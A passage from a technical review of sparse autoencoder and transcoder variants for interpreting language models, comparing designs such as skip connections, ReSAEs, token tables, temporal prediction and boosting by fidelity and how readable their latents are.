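Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian includes small responses belonging to those other things. Olah regards these responses as side effects of superposition that a transcoder needn't copy. He presents all this as preliminary. The toy model shows that memorising latents can form, but it doesn't show how common they are in language models.

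### Which latents match the original neurons

Researchers can check a transcoder's mechanism more directly if they know the original layer's true units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on a token. They then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active.

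The transcoder's reconstruction error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the autoencoder. Its latents also matched the neurons' true output directions better, with an average cosine of 0.71 between each direction and the closest latent, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better under different sparsity rules and with different numbers of active latents. However, 0.71 is well short of a perfect match, and the transcoder had the right form to copy the layer. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test a skip connection, and the rank argument gives little reason to add one here, because the layer's Jacobian has a rank of at most eight.

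For ordinary MLPs, which are much less sparse, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. About two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, such latents accounted for 58% of all latent activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. In the Jacobian test on Gemma 3 4B, these latents alone matched the full transcoder's score of 0.3, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05.

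Most of the other latents also did not recur across training runs. In a TopK transcoder with about a million latents, only 22,000 had a close match in a second run, and roughly half of those were neuron-like. Many of the rest had hardly moved from their random starting directions.

These results make it doubtful that most latents in a wide transcoder correspond to steps in the layer's computation. The test favours neuron-like latents, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. Olah's point about superposition also suggests that a good latent for a feature spread over many neurons would match the Jacobian imperfectly. Even so, a combined score of 0.05 is very low. The other latents can still detect real properties of text. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent usually fired most strongly on the phrase itself, while the best neuron almost never did.

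### How cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

An ordinary transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the original, because it has to reproduce the true output of each MLP layer. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but probably not if their memory has to match after every step. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match every layer's output, but its latents can each read from one layer and write to many later ones, so it can produce a later result without using the intermediate result.

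Suppose property a causes the first MLP to write b, and the second MLP reads b and writes c. Two latents can represent the two steps. Alternatively, one latent can read a in the first layer, write b to the first output, and write c to the second. Both arrangements reconstruct both outputs exactly. If b and c are directions of length one, the penalties are:

| | Active latents | Penalty per active latent | Penalty by total decoder length |
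|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 2 | 2λ | 2λ |
| Shortcut | 1 | λ | 1.41λ |

The second penalty is smaller for the shortcut because concatenating two unit-length decoder directions gives a vector of length √2. If the penalty instead summed the lengths for each layer separately, it would be 2λ for the shortcut too, removing this advantage. A per-layer transcoder can't get this reduction because it needs an active latent in the second layer either way.

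The shortcut misrepresents the model. If a researcher removed b between the two layers, c would disappear from the original model but not from the replacement. Someone testing whether a model works through intermediate steps or has memorised the answer could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

The size of the dictionary limits how many shortcuts it can hold. Suppose c requires both b and another property, and each of these has ten possible causes. The step-by-step version needs 21 latents, one for each cause and one for the combination. Shortcuts need 100 latents for the pairs, plus 20 for causes that occur alone. But with shortcuts, each pair would activate only one latent instead of three, so a wide dictionary trained for sparsity may still learn them.

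Some of this writing across layers is legitimate, because several MLPs may build up the same feature together. In that case, a single latent that writes to all of them is a simpler and accurate description. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two public cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more to later layers resembled single neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The result fits the shortcut argument, but a latent for a feature that several layers build together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

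*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of an image model. Both stayed close to the original's performance in late layers, and both got worse when they replaced every layer for all tokens. The study then uses the cross-layer version because it breaks a later output into contributions from earlier layers, but the similar performance doesn't show that those contributions are real.

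*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* tries to build faithfulness into training. Its latents can be computed either from the original model's activations or from earlier latents, with each latent receiving input from only a small set of them. In the second mode, the replacement model uses little from the original except its attention patterns and normalisation factors. Because this mode could learn different mechanisms, the loss includes a term that keeps it close to the first. That term would not remove a shortcut that the first mode had already learned.

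On the six-layer Pythia-70M, allowing more connections lowered the reconstruction error, but the error stayed high and many latents died. One latent for capitalised words after "of" had 169 inputs. Most of these seemed to fire on "of" in different contexts, so the method had not found a single direction for "of".

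## Subtracting what can be predicted before sparse coding

A skip connection and the latents beside it train together, so the loss alone settles which part of the output each supplies. Other designs impose more of a division. They predict part of the activation, leave the remainder to a sparse autoencoder, and add the prediction back. In the simplest version,

x̂ = p + SAE(x − p)

where p is the prediction. Subtracting the mean activation, as many autoencoders do, is a trivial case. As with a bypass path, a good prediction can raise the variance explained without improving the latents.

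The inputs to p determine whether information can bypass the features. A prediction from the current token can carry only the token's identity, and one from sparse codes only what those codes contain. A prediction from raw activations is a bypass path, like the low-rank and PC1 paths, and can carry any information in the activations that p's functional form allows.

### Predicting one layer from another

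Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so much of what a later layer contains was already there earlier. Autoencoders trained separately on several layers learn this shared material again each time. To avoid the repetition, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, train each later autoencoder only on what an earlier layer doesn't predict:

1. Choose a few layers. For Pythia-1.4B, these were layers 0, 6, 12 and 18.
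2. Fit an affine map from each chosen layer to the next by ridge regression, using 500,000 tokens. If h₁ and h₂ are a token's activations at two consecutive chosen layers, the prediction of h₂ is A₁h₁ + c₁.
3. Subtract the prediction to get the remainder, r₂ = h₂ − (A₁h₁ + c₁), and rescale it to a standard size.
4. Train a separate BatchTopK autoencoder on each layer's remainder. The first chosen layer has no predecessor, so its autoencoder works on the activation minus its mean.
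5. Reconstruct the layers in order, applying each map to the previous layer's reconstruction: ĥ₂ = A₁ĥ₁ + c₁ + SAE₂(r₂).

Training subtracts a prediction based on the true h₁, but the final step uses the reconstruction ĥ₁. Leaving out constants and scale factors, the third chosen layer's reconstruction is

ĥ₃ = D₃z₃ + A₂D₂z₂ + A₂A₁D₁z₁

where D and z are each layer's decoder and sparse code. No raw activation appears on the right-hand side, so nothing reaches the output without passing through latents. Each active latent still adds a fixed direction, which the maps carry forward to later layers.

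An error in reconstructing one layer can lower fidelity at the next. Suppose the activations at two layers are single numbers, 10 and 9, and the map predicts the second by multiplying the first by 0.8. The prediction is 8 and the remainder is 1. If the first autoencoder outputs 9 instead of 10, and the second codes the remainder exactly, the second layer's reconstruction is 0.8 × 9 + 1 = 8.2 instead of 9.

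The design has an advantage when both reconstructions replace activations in the same model run. The model computes its second activation from the first reconstruction, 9. If the model responds as the map predicts, the result is 8.2. Subtracting 0.8 × 9 leaves 1 again, the kind of input the second autoencoder was trained on. An ordinary autoencoder would receive 8.2 instead of the original 9, and with several layers replaced, its inputs could drift far from its training data.

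On Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents per layer and 40, 80, 160 or 320 of them active. Across these settings, ReSAEs explained 0.780–0.864 of the variance, compared with 0.823–0.902 for ordinary autoencoders. But ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level when every autoencoder read activations from an unmodified run. With 320 active latents, ReSAEs gave a cross-entropy of 2.398 nats, 0.138 above the intact model's 2.260.

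Poduval and colleagues conclude that subtracting predictable structure steers the dictionary towards directions the model uses. That may be right, but the comparison also gives ReSAEs more latents. Each replacement overwrites the whole residual stream, so when all the inputs are clean, only the reconstruction at layer 18 affects the final loss. An ordinary autoencoder builds that reconstruction from k active latents, while a ReSAE also draws on the codes from layers 0, 6 and 12, for up to 4k in total. Someone reading all four codes would read the same number of latents under either design, but a matched-budget test of layer 18 would give the ordinary autoencoder 4k too.

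Replacing the layers in sequence is harder because each autoencoder must work with the output of earlier replacements. Ordinary autoencoders did better at very low L0, and ReSAEs did better at 160 and 320 active latents. This makes sense because the maps can't recover information that a sparse code missed at an earlier layer.

Poduval and colleagues also compare how much the model degrades when all the layers are replaced together with the sum of the degradation from replacing each one alone. For ordinary autoencoders, the joint degradation was far below the sum, especially at low L0, though this isn't a fault in itself. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active latents, the two were much closer. This makes the effect of replacing several layers easier to predict from single-layer tests, but not necessarily smaller.

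ReSAEs have a clearer advantage on Gemma-2-9B. Poduval and colleagues used 160 active latents per layer and chose every fourth, sixth or eighth layer between layers 2 and 26. With clean inputs, splicing in the reconstructions raised the loss by only 0.026–0.058 nats, though with seven layers the last reconstruction could draw on 1,120 latents. The table shows results for the harder sequential test, and for sparse probing on the seven-layer set.

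| | Ordinary | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Splice cost in sequence (nats) | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 86.5% | 90.1% |

Splicing in ReSAE reconstructions raises the loss by about half as much, but even the smallest increase, 0.743, means that the probability of the correct token roughly halves on a typical prediction. The single-latent probing gain of 5.4 points exceeds the 3.5-point threshold from Chanin's audit. On Pythia, ordinary autoencoders usually scored better on spurious correlation removal and ReSAEs mostly scored better on targeted probe perturbation, but both scores are unreliable.

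A ReSAE has no bypass path around its latents, but its maps can hide computation in the same way as a transcoder's skip matrix. If "France" at layer 6 usually leads to "Paris" by layer 12, the map can predict "Paris", and the layer 12 dictionary needs no latent for it in those cases. Someone who reads only that dictionary would see only what the map did not predict.

### Looking up the current token

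A prediction can also come from the text itself. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, give the autoencoder a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = Dz + c + table[current token]

The encoder still reads the full activation, so this design does not subtract the prediction before encoding. But the loss affects the decoder as subtraction would, because the latents only have to reconstruct the part of the activation that the table doesn't.

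Dooms and Wilhelm add the table because common tokens dominate the training data. They estimate that 35–45% of latents in a published GPT-2 dictionary mainly reconstruct common single tokens. The current token also accounts for a surprising amount of the activation, even in deep layers. In Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, more than 20% of activations in context were closer to the context-free activation of their own token, or of a nearly identical one, than to that of any other token. They therefore initialize each table entry to the activation the model produces for that token with no earlier text.

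On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table matched the reconstruction error of ordinary autoencoders with about 25% fewer active latents. They also reached the ordinary autoencoders' final error 6 to 10 times sooner. On Pythia-1.4B, the table cut the rise in cross-entropy from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. Those autoencoders trained on only 70 million tokens, so some of the gap might close with longer training.

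The latents seem to change in the intended way. Fewer than 5% of those in the tokenized dictionaries responded to any single token on its own. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each autoencoder from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average for TopK rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample is tiny, but the change addresses a known weakness of automated interpretability, which gives high scores to latents that only identify a word.

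This table lets information bypass the latents, but only information available from the current token alone. Although it is easy to tell when an entry applies, it is harder to tell what its vector contains, since the entry for "Paris" may include being a city, being in France and being a first name.

This could make absorption worse. In the earlier dog example, the table's entry for "dog" could hold both the animal direction and the dog direction. An "animal" latent would then have nothing to add on the word "dog", and training for sparsity would tend to switch it off there. The table can also store the general feature without adding to L0, whereas a "dog" latent counts towards L0 whenever it is active. Dooms and Wilhelm didn't test for absorption.

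### Predicting from earlier tokens

Much of an activation also depends on the preceding text. If a passage is about Harry Potter, that fact persists from one token to the next. *Priors in Time* reports that the previous 500 tokens' activations can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the code into a predicted part and a novel part that share one dictionary:

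x̂ = D(z_pred + z_new)

To get the predicted part, the method encodes every earlier token's activation without a sparsity limit. An attention layer then averages those codes, weighting each by how well its token matches the current activation. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step codes what remains after subtracting Dz_pred, and only this novel code counts towards L0.

The predicted part carries more information around the sparse code than the word "prediction" suggests, because it is computed from raw activations and the current activation helps set the weights. If two earlier tokens have codes u and w, the prediction can lie anywhere between u and w, and its position conveys something about the current token. With hundreds of earlier tokens, there are hundreds of such weights. The attention layer limits what they can convey, and versions with smaller attention matrices reconstructed about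 as well, so the effective capacity may be modest. But an L0 that leaves out these weights still understates what a person must read.

The extra path brought little or no gain in fidelity. On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for BatchTopK. A version trained with only the predicted part explained 29–40%, so much of the method's fidelity depends on the novel code.

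The gain comes from the predicted part, whose codes were similar for tokens within the same event in a story and different across events. In conversations, they separated the user's words from the assistant's. When the model read a random walk through a graph of everyday words, the predicted codes reproduced the graph's shape. Replacing the last token's predicted code with another word's changed the model's next prediction as expected for four of nine words, and no other code allowed such edits. Ordinary autoencoders and the novel code mostly tracked fast changes from word to word.

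People would like to find these properties in features, but here they appear in a dense code, which researchers interpret through similarity maps and clustering instead of latent by latent. The novel code yields familiar features such as "optimism" and "university", but the evidence is a set of examples without systematic scores. The novel code could also miss a subject that stays the same for many tokens, because that subject is no longer new.

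Training is also less stable than in a ReSAE, which fits its maps first, because the predicted and novel parts compete to explain the activation. On Llama models with TopK, the novel part often took over suddenly, making the prediction useless, but switching to BatchTopK prevented this. *Priors in Time* suggests training the prediction on its own error and fitting the novel code only to the remainder.

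*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes predictions over time from sparse features instead of raw activations, correcting the current reconstruction with the features active a few tokens earlier. With features from one token back, the fitted weights were mostly positive, meaning that a feature tends to keep contributing along its own direction after it fires. The correction can use only information that earlier latents represented, so it differs from Temporal Feature Analysis much as a ReSAE differs from a dense path between layers.

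### Stacking autoencoders on errors

If the predictor is itself a sparse autoencoder, the second autoencoder models the first one's reconstruction error. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, use this approach to adapt an existing dictionary to specialised text. They freeze the first autoencoder and train a second, with 1,024 latents, to predict that error from the activation. About five of these latents are active per token.

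| Text (Qwen-2.5-7B) | Active latents | Variance explained | Cross-entropy after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 47 → 52 | 57.1% → 71.6% | 0.935 → 0.767 |
| Russian | 57 → 62 | 45.5% → 72.5% | 4.716 → 2.060 |
| UN debates | 56 → 61 | 69.3% → 77.4% | 2.464 → 2.279 |

On general text, the second autoencoder rarely fired and the results changed by less than 1%. Both contributions are sparse, so no part of the reconstruction bypasses the features. Adding the two outputs is the same as using one dictionary that contains both sets of latents.

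However, training on the error may not be essential. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the original dictionary and trained only those, variance explained on UN debates was also 77.4%, with 64 active latents instead of 61. With the old latents frozen, the new ones have almost the same task either way, so similar results are expected. Most of the improvement probably comes from having new latents for the new text. Fine-tuning the whole dictionary raised variance explained on the debates to 85.0%, but lowered it on general text from about 72% to 51.5%.

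*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) repeats the process. Each new autoencoder takes the error left by the previous ones as input and reconstructs it, a procedure called boosting. On Gemma 2 2B, eight autoencoders together explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for a single autoencoder with the same total number of latents. On Pythia-160M, the figures were 99.8% and 98.7%.

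The total number of active latents grows with every stage. Gadgil and colleagues respond that each member is sparse and its latents are about as easy to describe as before. On Gemma, the automated interpretability score was 0.814 for the boosted set and 0.805 for the single large autoencoder. This addresses the concern about individual latents, but a person explaining one token still has to read the active latents from all eight members. Gadgil and colleagues also report training the single autoencoder to a comparable sparsity, which makes its lower fidelity more informative than that of one small member would be.

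Later autoencoders tend to learn narrower features. On Pythia-160M, the first autoencoder had a latent for programming vocabulary in general, while the last had one for terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Some later latents might only correct errors that earlier autoencoders introduced. These latents would improve reconstruction without corresponding to anything the model represents.

### Combining features to predict the error

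In *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), the predictor takes the autoencoder's own latents as input instead of the activation. Claflin's idea is that the error might contain information about how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" means something different beside "birthday" than beside "diagnosis", and a sum of separate directions can't express that.

The predictor is a factorization machine, a model with a linear part and a pairwise part. If zᵢ is a latent's value and vᵢ a learned list of 300 numbers for that latent, the pairwise part computes

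½[(sum of vᵢzᵢ)² − sum of (vᵢzᵢ)²]

separately for each of the 300 positions. Expanding the square shows that this equals the sum of (vᵢzᵢ)(vⱼzⱼ) over all pairs of latents. With only one active latent, the result is zero. A further small network turns the 300 numbers into a correction to the activation.

On a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, Claflin first trained the predictor after the autoencoder, which cut the error by 23%. Training both together cut the error by 41.3%, from 0.275 for an autoencoder alone to 0.162. KL divergence from the original predictions fell by 51.6%.

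Nearly all of this came from the linear part. It supplied 95.5% of the correction in the first experiment, and in the second it reduced KL divergence by 50.9% on its own. But a linear function of the latents is only another decoder. If the linear part multiplies the code by a matrix W, then

Dz + Wz = (D + W)z

and a single decoder equal to D + W would do the same job. When both matrices read the same sparse code, the linear part can't represent any combination that an ordinary autoencoder couldn't. Its benefit must come from easier or longer training. If it instead read the scores before TopK discarded most of them, it would be a dense bypass path, and the improvement would say little about the features.

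Undertraining is a plausible explanation, since the joint experiment used only 5 million tokens for 50,000 latents. Claflin reports that an ordinary autoencoder of that size had an error of 0.136, lower than the joint model's 0.162. The settings may not be comparable, but the 41.3% figure depends on the choice of baseline.

The pairwise part alone reduced KL divergence by 8.6%, although most of this overlapped with the linear part's gain. Like other nonlinear decoders, it also makes a latent's effect depend on which others are active. To interpret the pairwise part, Claflin trained another sparse autoencoder on the 300 numbers. Changing one of its 7,500 latents affected formal and emotional words in a way that was not simply additive (p = 0.027). He chose that latent because it responded strongly to formality and emotion, so the result needs repeating on other latents. The texts that activated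 such latents most strongly ended in words like "that" or in punctuation, and he concludes that these latents remain largely opaque.

### Removing directions that later layers use little

One recent design subtracts part of the activation without predicting it. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) compute a Jacobian, averaged over many texts, that measures how small changes at one layer affect the model's final layer. A singular value decomposition of this average Jacobian ranks the directions by their effect. In Gemma-2-2B, they drop the 768 directions with the least effect, which they call quiet, and the autoencoder codes only the other 1,536, which they call live.

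By default, nothing that was subtracted is added back. The table shows the loss recovered under each kind of replacement, for two layers and with 40 or 80 active latents.

| Replacement | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained on the full activation | 97–99% |
| Exact live part, no autoencoder | 92–95% |
| Reconstructed live part | 89–94% |
| Reconstructed live part plus exact quiet part | 99% |

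The second row shows that the quiet directions matter to the predictions, even though their average effect is small. Noroozi and colleagues point out that a direction with little effect on average can have a large effect in a particular context. The last row uses a 768-dimensional bypass path that copies a third of the activation's coordinates exactly. Its 99% helps show where the loss comes from, but it doesn't measure how good the features are.

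*Shaped SAEs* also introduces an autoencoder with a learned affine map before the sparse code and another after it. The output depends on the input only through the active latents, so these maps don't create a bypass path. With 40 or 80 active latents, this design beat the available baselines on *SAEBench*'s smaller set of probing tasks, whether or not the quiet directions had been removed. The improvement was marginal on the 113-dataset version, which Chanin found much less noisy.

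### The designs compared

The table sets these designs beside the dense paths and skip connections from the two preceding sections.

| Design | What the added path reads | What it can carry | Can a person read it? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank path | Current activation | 24 learned directions | Not yet | Up to 84% fewer dense latents, better sparse probing |
| PC1 path | Current activation | One fixed direction | Partly, mainly as position | Important latents recur across training runs |
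| Skip connection in a transcoder | MLP input | Any linear function of the input | Not yet | About 40% lower splice cost on Pythia-160M |
| ReSAE | Reconstruction of an earlier layer | Only what earlier latents hold | The latents, but not the maps | Lower splice cost across several layers, except at very low L0 |
| Token table | Current token | One fixed vector per token | When it applies, but not all it contains | About 25% fewer active latents at equal error |
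| Temporal prediction | Earlier activations, weighted using the current one | Mixtures of earlier tokens' codes | Through similarity maps and clustering | Shows events and speakers, with little change in fidelity |
| Second autoencoder for specialised text | Current activation, through a sparse code | About five more latents per token | Like other latents | 8 to 27 points more variance explained with Qwen |
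| Boosting | Remaining error, through sparse codes | More latents at every stage | Like other latents, but with more to read | 99.5% of variance explained in Gemma 2 2B, up from 94.8% |
| Factorization machine | The autoencoder's latents | Linear and pairwise combinations | Largely not | 41% lower error, probably mostly from the extra decoder |
| Exact quiet part restored | Current activation | 768 directions, copied exactly | No | Loss recovered rises from 89–94% to 99% |
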